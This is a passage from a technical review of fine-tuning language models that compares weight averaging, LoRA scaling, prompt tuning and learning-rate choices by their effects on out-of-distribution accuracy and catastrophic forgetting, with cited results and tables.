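One could get around this by using a linearly probed model as the starting point, so that both models being averaged can do the task to some extent. This may not help much, though. On BOSS, the probed RoBERTa was less accurate than the fully fine-tuned one on all three OOD sets, whereas zero-shot CLIP was more accurate than fine-tuned CLIP on the shifted images.

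A generative model can attempt the task from instructions, but it may do it badly. Zero-shot T5-3B scored barely above chance on the out-of-distribution sentiment sets in BOSS.

Averaging can help even when the starting model is weak. Wortsman and colleagues also tested satellite images and photographs of wildlife, on which zero-shot CLIP was less than 30% accurate. Averaging raised accuracy under shift by 3.5 and 6.2 points over full fine-tuning. So we can't tell from T5-3B's poor zero-shot score whether averaging would help it with tweets. Wortsman and colleagues expected their findings to extend to language, but they tested only image classification.

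### Shrinking a LoRA update

For LoRA, weight interpolation amounts to turning down the update. If W is the frozen matrix and BA the update (with any scaling constant included in B), averaging the original and tuned matrices gives

(1 − α)W + α(W + BA) = W + αBA

The W terms add up to W, and the update is multiplied by α. This holds exactly for any rank and for every matrix that LoRA changes. A user who keeps the update separate from the model can therefore try different values of α without storing a second full set of weights.

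The factor α has to multiply either the product or only one of the two matrices, because halving both A and B would leave a quarter of the update. The identity applies only to the weights. The network's output doesn't change linearly with them, so half the update can produce much more or much less than half the change in behaviour.

### Accuracy on the same task with unfamiliar text

The most informative text study, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), compares fine-tuned models with each other, not with the pretrained model. The researchers examined 100 BERT models trained on the inference dataset MNLI that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the head and the order of the training examples. For each pair of models, they measured the loss at ten equal steps along the line between their weights.

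Some pairs of models had large barriers between them, which split the models into groups of 88 and 12. The larger group averaged 84.4% on MNLI and the smaller one 83.9%. The gap was much wider on a part of HANS where the two sentences share their words but the second doesn't follow from the first, with the larger group averaging 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%.

Neither group was robust, since even 30.1% is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The smaller group's models, however, tended to do better on another part of HANS, which tests whether a model wrongly assumes that a sentence implies each of its own clauses. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller group mostly ignored word order and grammar, while the larger group used grammar but learned a faulty rule about it.

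The split was less striking on other tasks. Models trained on the paraphrase dataset QQP also formed two groups, but their average F1 differed by only 1.2 points on altered questions and 0.7 on ordinary ones. On the grammar test CoLA, only one of 48 models fell outside the main group. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, did better on HANS and formed no clear groups, though its barriers were similar in size.

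Random heads probably cause some of the barriers, as in the small network. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT with LP-FT, which gives every run nearly the same head before full training starts, the barriers became much smaller. But different heads can't be the whole explanation, because 88 models with different random heads ended up in one group.

These barriers matter most when several fine-tuned models are averaged into a "model soup". *Model soups* (2022) reports that, on CLIP, a soup can reach combinations of ID and OOD accuracy beyond the curve WiSE-FT traces between one tuned model and the original. Averaging the soup with the original weights further improved accuracy under shift. Juneja and colleagues report that soups help less in text classification and suggest that some of the averages fall on a barrier.

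Averaging only within a group would avoid the barriers, but models in the same group already make similar mistakes. In the larger MNLI group, moving towards the midpoint between two models' weights lowered the loss on HANS only slightly. In the smaller group it lowered the loss considerably, but accuracy didn't rise consistently.

Juneja and colleagues did not test pairs made up of a pretrained language model and its fine-tuned version, so a low-loss path between the two may still exist. The closest test with text classifiers used a model that could already do the task in place of the pretrained one. In *Cordyceps@LT-EDI*, Ninalga (2023) trained one model to detect homophobic and transphobic comments in five languages, continued training a copy on each language alone, and averaged each copy with the shared model. Ninalga tried averaging weights α in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the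 best F1 on held-out comments.

The first three columns of scores come from the standard test set. For the last three, Ninalga pooled all the data and split it at random ten times. The scores are F1:

| Language | One language | All languages | Averaged | One language, new splits | All languages, new splits | Averaged, new splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.0 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 94.0 |
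| Hindi | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 47.8 | 54.1 | 93.2 |
| Malayalam | 96.5 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 83.4 | 82.7 | 93.0 |
| Spanish | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 91.0 | 93.2 | 87.7 |
| Tamil | 92.7 | 92.3 | 92.7 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 89.5 |

Averaging made almost no difference on the standard test, but on the new splits it appears to have produced an excellent English model from two poor ones. Ninalga suggests that the training and test sets had very different proportions of each label, and that averaging protected the model against this mismatch.

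That explanation is hard to accept, because random splits should give the training and test sets similar proportions of each label. It is also odd that the separate models fell by more than 30 points in English and Hindi while the averaged ones stayed close to their standard scores. A difference in how the scores were calculated seems at least as likely an explanation as a real gain. Even if the gain is real, a change in the proportion of hateful comments is a different kind of shift from a new website or topic.

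### Forgetting after training on human preferences

Averaging has worked better for reducing forgetting. For this purpose, the original model only needs to have the abilities its users want to keep, and doesn't need to be good at the new task.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give replies that people prefer. They first taught OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, to follow instructions. In their main experiments, they then generated 32 replies to each prompt, used a reward model to select the best one, and fine-tuned OpenLLaMA on the selected replies. They repeated this over several rounds. As the reward rose, the model got worse at translation and reading comprehension.

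They averaged the final model with the instruction-following version rather than the raw pretrained model. Over a range of α, this gave a better tradeoff between reward and lost abilities than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, LoRA, distillation and penalties on weight changes. It also beat replaying pretraining text on common-sense questions and translation, even though the replayed text was up to four times the size of the RLHF data, but it did not beat replay on reading comprehension.

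Averaging some layers worked better than averaging others. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the model's other abilities.

Their explanation uses a simplified model in which two networks each rely on n features, n₀ of which they share, and each feature fails with probability p. Averaging then helps more when the two tasks have the same labels than when they have none in common, and the difference is

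F(√2·(1 − p)·n / √(n + n₀)) − F((1 − p)·√n)

where F is a function that rises with its input. If the networks use exactly the same features, n₀ equals n and the difference is zero. If they share none, the value inside the first F is √2 times the value inside the second. The average does better because separate sets of features are less likely to fail together. Lin and colleagues argue that tasks look more alike in a network's early layers, which handle things like the representation of words, so averaging should help most there.

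The formula also gives a reason to expect gains in OOD accuracy, where the labels stay the same and only the text changes. But it assumes that the averaged features still work together, and the barriers between BERT models show that this assumption can fail on text.

Lin and colleagues then gave each block its own α, chosen to keep the reward high. They tested this on Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model based on Mistral-7B, and all four measures improved slightly. The model's win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4 rose from 8.10% to 9.32%, and its scores rose by 1.5 points on reading comprehension, 0.7 on translation and 0.2 on common sense.

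They recommend α = 0.2 and report that it doesn't hurt alignment. This is surprising because, by their formula, α = 0.2 would keep only a fifth of RLHF's change to the weights. Anyone copying this setting should check which model the 0.2 applies to.

### Forgetting in newer models

The clearest picture of the tradeoff comes from a LoRA update. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemSFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 500,000 biology examples, many of them about DNA, RNA or protein sequences. They then scaled the update by different values of α. The general score averages five tests, one of which measures how well the model follows instructions:

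| α | Biology | General average | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 6.6 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
| 0.2 | 8.3 | 83.2 | 85.8 |
| 0.4 | 19.1 | 83.1 | 85.4 |
| 0.6 | 27.4 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| 0.8 | 31.2 | 78.0 | 63.8 |
| 1 (full LoRA update) | 32.1 | 73.6 | 44.0 |

Removing a fifth of the update (α = 0.8) kept about 97% of the gain in biology and nearly halved the drop in general test scores. At α = 0.6, the model kept 82% of the gain and lost 1.1 points on the general tests, compared with 9.6 for the full update. If both scores had changed in proportion to α, it would have kept 60% of the gain and lost about 5.8 points.

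Worse instruction following accounts for almost nine-tenths of the fall in the general average. The model's score on mathematics hardly changed even with the full update. The experiment therefore doesn't show that averaging restores many kinds of knowledge.

Wang and colleagues didn't average the weights of the fully fine-tuned model, which had learned more biology (41.2) but forgotten much more (51.8 on the general tests). They also trained LoRA on an equal mix of biology and general examples. This scored 34.5 on biology and 78.5 on the general tests, better than α = 0.8 on both, but required twice as many training examples.

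Results for full fine-tuning depend heavily on the task. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) includes WiSE-FT as a baseline and measures forgetting with four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Training Llama3-8B on RTE, an inference task, cut its average on these tests from 62.0 to 14.0. WiSE-FT raised the average to 43.3 and lowered the RTE score only from 89.0 to 88.9. For Qwen2-7B, the average fell from 75.6 to 14.4 and recovered to 68.7, again with almost no loss on RTE.

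After training on the question-answering dataset WikiQA, however, both models with WiSE-FT averaged around 12 to 13 on the general-ability tests. They did about as well as guessing on the two multiple-choice tests and scored zero on mathematics and programming. Even when Llama3-8B was trained on RTE, three other methods preserved more of its general abilities than WiSE-FT did, with averages between 56.2 and 61.8, although their RTE scores were 0.3 to 4.6 points lower.

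Averaging can also lose too much of the new skill. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), WiSE-FT kept the common-sense scores of Llama 3.2 3B at their original level after training on mathematics. But the model scored 9.94 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. A larger α might have balanced the two better.

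More complicated methods don't always improve much on simple averaging. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) tests several methods that restrict the directions in which the weights can move during training, using OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model. At equal levels of forgetting, these methods lowered the loss on the training task slightly more than WiSE-FT did, but with three runs each, none of the differences was statistically significant. Averaging can also be applied on top of these methods.

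The main negative result comes from models with much more extensive training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, 2025) averaged each of three 7-billion-weight models with the checkpoint it started from. They tracked individual questions, so that gains on some wouldn't mask losses on others, and corrected for lucky guesses.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, mixing in even a small share of the original weights made performance worse. The damage was severe for OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model. OpenThinker-7B, an earlier reasoning model, improved slightly overall but got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

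Harmon and colleagues suspect that these models' weights had moved too far from their starting points for averaging to work, but they didn't test this directly. If they are right, averaging should be safer after a short fine-tuning run on a few thousand examples than after the long training that turns a general model into a programming or reasoning model.

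## Does the answer change as models grow?

Freezing a model and training only a prompt gives lower accuracy on familiar text than full fine-tuning, but the gap shrinks as models get larger and often nearly disappears at 11 to 13 billion weights. There is less evidence on unfamiliar text. Size alone doesn't seem to make fully fine-tuned models more robust than their in-distribution scores predict, although larger models perform better on new languages. Whether larger models forget less depends on how researchers measure forgetting. Very long pretraining can also make a model easier to damage through fine-tuning.

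### The cost of freezing

Lester and colleagues compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning on five sizes of T5, from 77 million to 11 billion weights, using the eight English tasks of SuperGLUE. Prompt tuning lagged behind in the smaller models, but in the largest it matched even a model fully fine-tuned on all eight tasks together, which was a stronger baseline than fine-tuning on each task separately.

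The largest model was also much less sensitive to the details of the prompt. Most of the smaller models needed more than one trained vector to do well, but the largest, with 11 billion weights, needed only one. Starting the prompt from random values instead of real words hurt the smaller models and made no difference to the largest. Lester and colleagues suggest that a larger model needs less signal to produce the desired behaviour.

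These are all ID results. Lester and colleagues did not test how transfer to new domains changes with size, but a later study with two of the same authors did so for new languages. Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, used mT5, a multilingual version of T5, and trained it only on English examples. The table shows how many points full fine-tuning was ahead of prompt tuning, so a negative number means that prompt tuning was better. The figures for other languages are averages over eight languages for question answering, six for paraphrases and 39 for names:

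| Task | English, 580 million weights | English, 13 billion | Other languages, 580 million | Other languages, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (XQuAD) | 8.0 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Paraphrase detection (PAWS-X) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Name recognition (WikiANN) | 4.0 | 0.2 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

In English, the gap between prompt tuning and full fine-tuning had nearly closed by 13 billion weights on all three tasks, much as it had with T5. It shrank in the other languages too, but full fine-tuning was still four points ahead on question answering. Because the two methods were almost level in English, full fine-tuning also had higher effective robustness on that task. Name recognition is the exception, and its average combines large differences in both directions. At 13 billion weights, prompt tuning was ahead by 13.4 points in Turkish and behind by 11.5 in Persian.

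Freezing the original weights can still hurt large models' performance, though. With one training example per class, prefix tuning did far worse than full fine-tuning even on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA2 chat model.

### Fully fine-tuned models of different sizes

Awadalla and colleagues tested whether size affected effective robustness within two families of models, BERT and GPT-2, fully fine-tuned on SQuAD. Models in the same family share a design and pretraining text, so size is the main difference between them. Effective robustness was not strongly correlated with the number of weights in either family.

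Larger models could still do better on the other question-answering sets, but only by about as much as their SQuAD scores predicted. The range of sizes was narrow by current standards, since the largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights.

Larger size seemed to help more in the few-shot results, where GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B were more robust than the smaller models, but their architecture could equally be the reason. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that models with better zero-shot abilities generalise better after a little fine-tuning.

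Results from other experiments are also mixed. Li and Liang's prefixes had a much smaller advantage over full fine-tuning on new topics with GPT-2 Large than with GPT-2 Medium, as one would expect if full fine-tuning did less harm to larger models. But in the sentiment experiments by Liu, Kumar and colleagues, larger BERT models were less robust to one of the shifts.

### One summarisation task at five sizes

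The most detailed evidence on size comes from a summarisation task in which Vu and colleagues varied both the size of the model and the number of trained weights. They trained mT5 to summarise English how-to guides and tested it on guides in 17 other languages. They scored the summaries with a version of ROUGE that splits text into word pieces, so that it also works for languages like Thai that don't put spaces between words. Averaging their results over the 17 languages gives:

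| Weights | English, full | English, prompt | Other languages, full | Other languages, prompt | Difference in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 38.0 | 24.5 | 18.0 | 16.0 | −2.0 |
| 580 million | 39.6 | 29.8 | 18.6 | 18.5 | −0.1 |
| 1.2 billion | 42.6 | 35.3 | 23.8 | 24.2 | +0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 45.0 | 38.4 | 26.9 | 28.8 | +1.9 |
| 13 billion | 46.7 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 32.1 | +0.8 |

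Larger models clearly did better with full fine-tuning here. From the smallest to the largest, the score rose by 8.7 points in English and 13.3 in the other languages. The smallest models had barely learned to transfer. In French, Russian, Vietnamese and Thai, they scored about as well as a program that copies the first 64 word pieces of the guide.

But in the other languages, full fine-tuning went from two points ahead of prompt tuning to slightly behind as the models grew, although it scored higher in English at every size. Prompt tuning therefore has higher effective robustness on this task, partly because its English scores are lower, as with the in-context models in question answering.

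At 13 billion weights, the results again varied widely around the average. Prompt tuning scored higher in 11 of the 17 languages, by as much as 7.3 points in Thai, but 8.9 points lower in Chinese. In Hindi it scored 5.2 points lower and varied a lot between runs, because some prompts led the model to write many of its summaries entirely in English.

Writing in the wrong language was the main problem for full fine-tuning too. Vu and colleagues ran a language detector on the summaries of Russian guides and averaged its confidence that the text was Russian. The average was 0% for the smallest model and 57.5% for the largest with full fine-tuning, compared with 10.1% and 84.4% with prompt tuning. Larger models therefore kept to the right language more often, but not in every case. For Thai, the average with full fine-tuning peaked at 35.4% with 1.2 billion weights and fell to 16.8% with 13 billion.

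Two of the researchers, native speakers of Vietnamese and Hindi, read 50 of the largest model's summaries for each method. The fully fine-tuned model often switched between English and the target language, sometimes several times in a sentence, but a bilingual reader could follow it. In Vietnamese, its summaries were about as good as those from prompt tuning once the reader mentally translated the English words. Full fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model's ability to stay in the target language more than its ability to summarise. This may be why full fine-tuning did so well on cross-lingual question answering and paraphrase detection. In those tasks the model copies its answer from the passage or gives a fixed label, so it has little chance to drift into English.

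#### How many weights to train

Vu and colleagues also varied the length of the prompt. These are the scores for the 13-billion-weight model:

| Trained | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vector | 37.8 | 36.4 |
| 10 vectors | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| 100 vectors | 43.4 | 37.4 |
| 1,000 vectors | 40.8 | 37.8 |
| All weights | 46.7 | 30.1 |

With a prompt of ten trained vectors, the model was 11.1 points better than the fully fine-tuned one in Thai and 5.5 points worse in English. Vu and colleagues conclude that extra capacity helps at first and then does harm, because the model uses it to learn more English. The change from 10 vectors to 100 fits this explanation, but the Thai score hardly changed from 100 to 1,000. Even the longest prompt is a tiny fraction of the model's size, so the number of trained weights can only be a rough guide to the harm.

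Two features of the experiment may favour prompt tuning. Before training the prompts, Vu and colleagues pretrained mT5 for another 100,000 steps on text in all its languages, which they apparently did not do for the fully fine-tuned models. This could have made the prompted models more likely to keep writing in Thai or Russian. They also chose the best checkpoint for each language using 250 labelled examples in that language. Prompt tuning got worse at Russian and Thai the longer it trained on English, so it had more to gain from stopping at the right moment. A developer with only English data couldn't choose the stopping point this way.

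The largest model on which anyone has compared full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning across a broad range of OOD text seems to be mT5, with 13 billion weights. Mosbach and colleagues used OPT models of up to 30 billion weights and also tried LoRA, but they trained on 16 examples and tested for one known shortcut. Awadalla and colleagues tested the largest OPT model, which has 175 billion weights, but only through prompts. Any claim about how full fine-tuning affects the robustness of models that size is an extrapolation.

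### Do larger models forget less?

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that larger models forget less. They pretrained five models in the style of GPT-2, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, and fully fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, such as research papers, emails and computer code. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on its pretraining text, and fitted a formula to the results:

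rise in loss = A · D^β / N^α + E

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in the fine-tuning set. The constants A, α, β and E are positive and differ between kinds of text. A larger model therefore forgets less, and a larger fine-tuning set makes it forget more, because the model trains for longer before it starts to overfit. The exponent α ranged from 0.32 for web pages to 0.81 for old books. Doubling the model's size reduces the first term by 20% at the low end and 43% at the high end.

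For research papers from arXiv, the fitted values are A = 1,523, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. After fine-tuning on three million tokens, the formula gives a rise of about 0.37 for the smallest model and 0.08 for the largest. Most of the 0.08 is the constant E, which has little to do with the arXiv papers. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to fine-tuning at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with, which undoes part of the final stage of pretraining.

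They also mixed pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. When a share p of the data is pretraining text, N in the formula becomes (1 + Bp)N, where B is 544 for the arXiv papers. Mixing in 1% therefore reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger would.

A formula fitted to models of up to 334 million weights predicted the larger models' loss on pretraining text to within 0.83%. That error is a percentage of the whole loss, not of the rise in loss. If the loss is around 3, an error of 0.83% is about 0.025, which is nearly a third of a rise of 0.08.

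The result reflects more than model size. Bethune and colleagues pretrained every model on about 100 tokens per weight, so the larger models were trained on far more text. They set each model's fine-tuning learning rate to a thirtieth of its highest pretraining rate. That pretraining rate was lower for the two largest models, so they were also fine-tuned at a lower rate.

#### The opposite result

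Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, report that larger models forgot more. They trained BLOOMZ, a multilingual model already trained to follow instructions, on five writing tasks in a row, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. They tested it on general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and measured forgetting as the average percentage drop in its scores during the sequence. On general knowledge, the drop was 9.5% for the model with 1.1 billion weights and 18.4% for the one with 7.1 billion.

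The larger models started with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so their scores could fall further. The four sizes started between 27% and 33% and all finished between 23.8% and 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The smallest model could show little forgetting on this test because it started barely above chance.

Luo and colleagues mention the higher starting scores as a possible explanation. Their reading comprehension results show how much the choice of measure matters. These questions also have four options, and the last column shows how much of each model's lead over guessing had gone by the end of the five tasks:

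| Weights | Before | After | Fall as a share of the starting score | Fall as a share of the lead over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.8 | 27.3 | 26% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.7 | 30.1 | 29% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 48.3 | 31.4 | 35% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.8 | 33.1 | 32% | 66% |

The larger models generally forgot more when forgetting is measured as a share of the starting score. When it is measured as a share of the lead over random guessing, the smallest model forgot the most and the largest forgot the least. The largest BLOOMZ model also had the highest final score in all three areas, so it would still be the best choice for someone who needed a model after this training.

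Luo and colleagues also trained the 7.1-billion-weight BLOOM, which is BLOOMZ without the instruction training. Its reading comprehension accuracy fell from 38.3 to 31.6, while BLOOMZ's fell from 48.8 to 33.1. By their measure, BLOOMZ forgot more than twice as much, although the two models are the same size and finished only 1.5 points apart. A difference in starting accuracy can therefore look like a large difference in forgetting.

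Higher starting scores can't explain everything, though. Alpaca, an instruction-trained version of LLaMA-7B, started higher than LLaMA in all three areas and still forgot much less. In the mT0 family, the 3.7-billion-parameter model finished below the 1.2-billion one on both MMLU (20.1 against 22.5) and reasoning (38.4 against 40.2). Lost knowledge can't be the only cause either, because an MMLU score of 20.1 is clearly below the roughly 25 that a model would get by guessing. Luo and colleagues used one order of tasks and the same learning rate at every size, which may have suited some models better than others.

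#### What an accuracy score can miss

Accuracy can also make forgetting look smaller than it is. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 6,400 instructions paired with answers. Its accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as before to just 67.2% of them. The correct answers it lost were nearly offset by new ones it gained. Some of the 32.8% of answers that changed presumably went from one wrong answer to another, so that figure overstates the forgetting.

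Kalajdzievski therefore measured forgetting by how far the tuned model's predictions on Wikipedia text had moved from the original model's. This measure doesn't depend on how accurate the original model was, so it is better suited to comparing models of different sizes. But Kalajdzievski used it on only one model. The scaling law in the title describes how forgetting grows with the number of training steps and the number of weights that LoRA adds, not with the size of the original model.

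Within that one model, forgetting depended mainly on how well it had learned the new data. A straight line relating the two losses explained about 95% of the variation in forgetting on the instruction data and 97% on recent news articles, largely regardless of LoRA's rank. This suggests another difficulty in comparing sizes, since a larger model that learns the new task better in the same number of steps may forget more for that reason alone. A fair test would compare models that had learned equally well, which neither Bethune and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues did.

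### Longer pretraining

Larger models usually get more pretraining text, and the amount of text can have its own effect on fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, the copy from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the copy from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several general tests, roughly level with a copy from 1.5 trillion.

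Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*. The drops are small, but they are averages over three runs, each copy using the learning rate that worked best for it. The general tests, which Springer and colleagues call out-of-distribution, measure forgetting.

Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model better but also more fragile. To test this, they pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained for longer. As an invented example, suppose more pretraining lowers a model's error from 30 to 28, but a fixed change to its weights now adds 6 to the error instead of 3. The error after the change rises from 33 to 34, so the extra pretraining has made the final model worse.

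Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern as noise. With longer pretraining, the fine-tuned model's error on pretraining text first fell and then rose, and it began rising earlier at higher learning rates. At a high enough rate, the models also got worse at the fine-tuning task. A lower rate limits the damage but can stop the model from learning the task properly.

These small models address a weakness in the OLMo evidence. The OLMo copies all came from one pretraining run, during which the learning rate was falling, so later copies differed from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues gave each small model its own complete learning-rate schedule, ending at zero, and still found the effect.

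Catastrophic overtraining did not appear in the 7-billion-weight OLMo models at up to 3 trillion tokens. Their size may have protected them, but they were also trained on far less text for their size. OLMo-1B showed the problem beyond about 2,500 tokens per weight, and 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per weight for a 7-billion-weight model. Springer and colleagues leave open whether the larger model would show the problem with more text.

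The same ratio helps reconcile these results with the formula of Bethune and colleagues, in which larger models forget less despite being pretrained on more text. Their models all had about 100 tokens of pretraining per weight, far below the ratio at which problems appeared in OLMo-1B. Developers now often go well beyond that. Llama 3 8B, for example, was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. A small model with that much pretraining may be easier to damage than its size would suggest.

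## How much of the loss comes from the training recipe?

Much of the forgetting blamed on full fine-tuning comes from how people train the model. They set the learning rate too high, use data that contain only the new task, or train on answers unlike what the model would write. Even when every weight can change, a gentler recipe often preserves most of the earlier abilities with only a small loss in the new skill. Freezing weights therefore looks like one of several ways to limit change, not a separate cause of robustness. Most of this evidence is about forgetting, though, and only the experiments with changed task rules come close to testing out-of-distribution accuracy.

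### What a fair comparison needs

An experiment that credits frozen weights with greater robustness has to rule out differences in the recipe:

- Each method needs its own learning rate, found by the same search. LoRA needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, so a shared rate puts one of them at a disadvantage.
- Each method needs enough steps on the same examples. A method that learns slowly may look robust only because it hasn't finished learning.
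- The models should reach the same ID accuracy, because a model that has learned less has usually changed less.
- Nobody should choose the checkpoint with labelled OOD data, as Vu and colleagues did.

Few comparisons between full fine-tuning and frozen models meet all these conditions. A simpler test is to train every weight and vary one part of the recipe at a time. If forgetting then ranges from severe to slight, the number of trainable weights can't be the cause of the difference.

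### The learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, ran this test with two learning rates. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on supplied answers.) They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations based on patient notes. The general score averages tests of instruction following, school mathematics and programming. These are averages over the three models:

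| Method | MedCalc, rate 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| With a penalty on weight change | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| With less weight on hard tokens | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |

With full fine-tuning, models trained at the lower learning rate scored 2.4 points lower on MedCalc overall, but 31 points higher on the general tests, than those trained at the higher rate. The MedCalc difference varied between models. Qwen2.5-3B scored 5.1 points lower at the lower rate, while Gemma3-4B scored 0.8 points higher.

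The LoRA results provide little evidence about freezing. LoRA barely learned the task, probably because both learning rates were too low for it. Its general average also includes a score of 12.41 for Gemma at both rates, although Gemma's MedCalc score rose from 22 to 39 between the two. An identical score from two differently trained models suggests a problem with the output format or the test rather than gradual forgetting.

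Lin, Wang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the harm. If training improves the model's loss on the new data by Δ, its loss on the old data rises by at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the formula doesn't promise that a low rate prevents all forgetting, and in some of their experiments it didn't.

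In a second result, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of hard tokens (those to which the model gives a low probability) in an example. Four times as many hard tokens therefore halve the safe step. A label alone contains very few hard tokens. On ESCI, a task of matching products to search queries, the higher learning rate did about as well as the lower one when the model wrote only the label. The learning rate may therefore matter less for sentiment classifiers than for models that learn to write out their reasoning.

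A low learning rate might help only because the model learns less. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tested this in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* by comparing models at the same training loss. They trained four models of about a billion weights each on Anthropic's human-preference data. At equal loss, the models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their features had turned further from the pretrained ones. All the models lost some ability, whatever the rate.

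Their explanation is that larger steps turn the features further for the same reduction in the loss. Doubling a step roughly doubles how far the features turn but less than doubles the reduction in the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a small step turns the features by 1 unit and lowers the loss by 1, while a step twice as large turns them by 2 units and lowers the loss by 1.6. Lowering the loss by 8 then takes eight small steps, which turn the features by 8 units in total, or five large steps, which turn them by 10.

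The learning rate used in pretraining seems to matter too. Springer and colleagues found catastrophic overtraining, which Rofin and colleagues attribute to the falling learning rate late in pretraining. They argue that lowering the rate leaves the model where small changes to its weights affect the loss more. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tiny models of 6 million weights, pretrained to a fixed loss on English and fine-tuned to the same loss on Spanish. Forgetting was lowest with a high pretraining rate and a low fine-tuning rate, although lowering the fine-tuning rate further had diminishing returns.

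Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) show in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that choosing training settings for the best score on a new task can cause heavy forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools, using various learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples in each step). The settings with the best tool-use score caused severe forgetting. A lower learning rate with smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but 9.27 points higher on tests of earlier abilities.

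They recommend choosing settings by the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in earlier abilities. This requires test data for those earlier abilities, which developers can usually get. This method doesn't help with an unforeseen shift, and an ability missing from the tests could still get worse unnoticed.

A low learning rate doesn't suit every task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that the small fixed rate that Lin, Wang and colleagues recommend severely hurt performance on the new task. It proposes changing the rate during training instead, with smaller updates when the risk of forgetting is high. But the experiments at equal loss show that two models can change all their weights, learn the same data equally well and forget very different amounts.

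### Penalties and resets

Another approach leaves every weight trainable but pulls it back towards its starting value. The penalty known as L2-SP adds the squared distance from the pretrained weights to the training loss:

total loss = L(θ) + μ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and μ sets the strength of the pull. Freezing is the extreme case, since an infinitely strong penalty on some of the weights would hold them exactly where they started.

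Mixout, which randomly resets weights to their pretrained values, has a similar effect. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019) introduced it in *Mixout* because fine-tuning a large model on few examples often failed. On the GLUE tasks, it made BERT's training much more stable and raised average accuracy. These results were in-distribution, and later tests of mixout by He and colleagues were less favourable.

The penalty tested by Lin, Wang and colleagues did little for newer models. It raised the general score by 1.5 points at the higher learning rate, while lowering the learning rate raised the score by 31 points. A stronger penalty might have done more, and Kumar and colleagues did improve OOD accuracy on images with a penalty.

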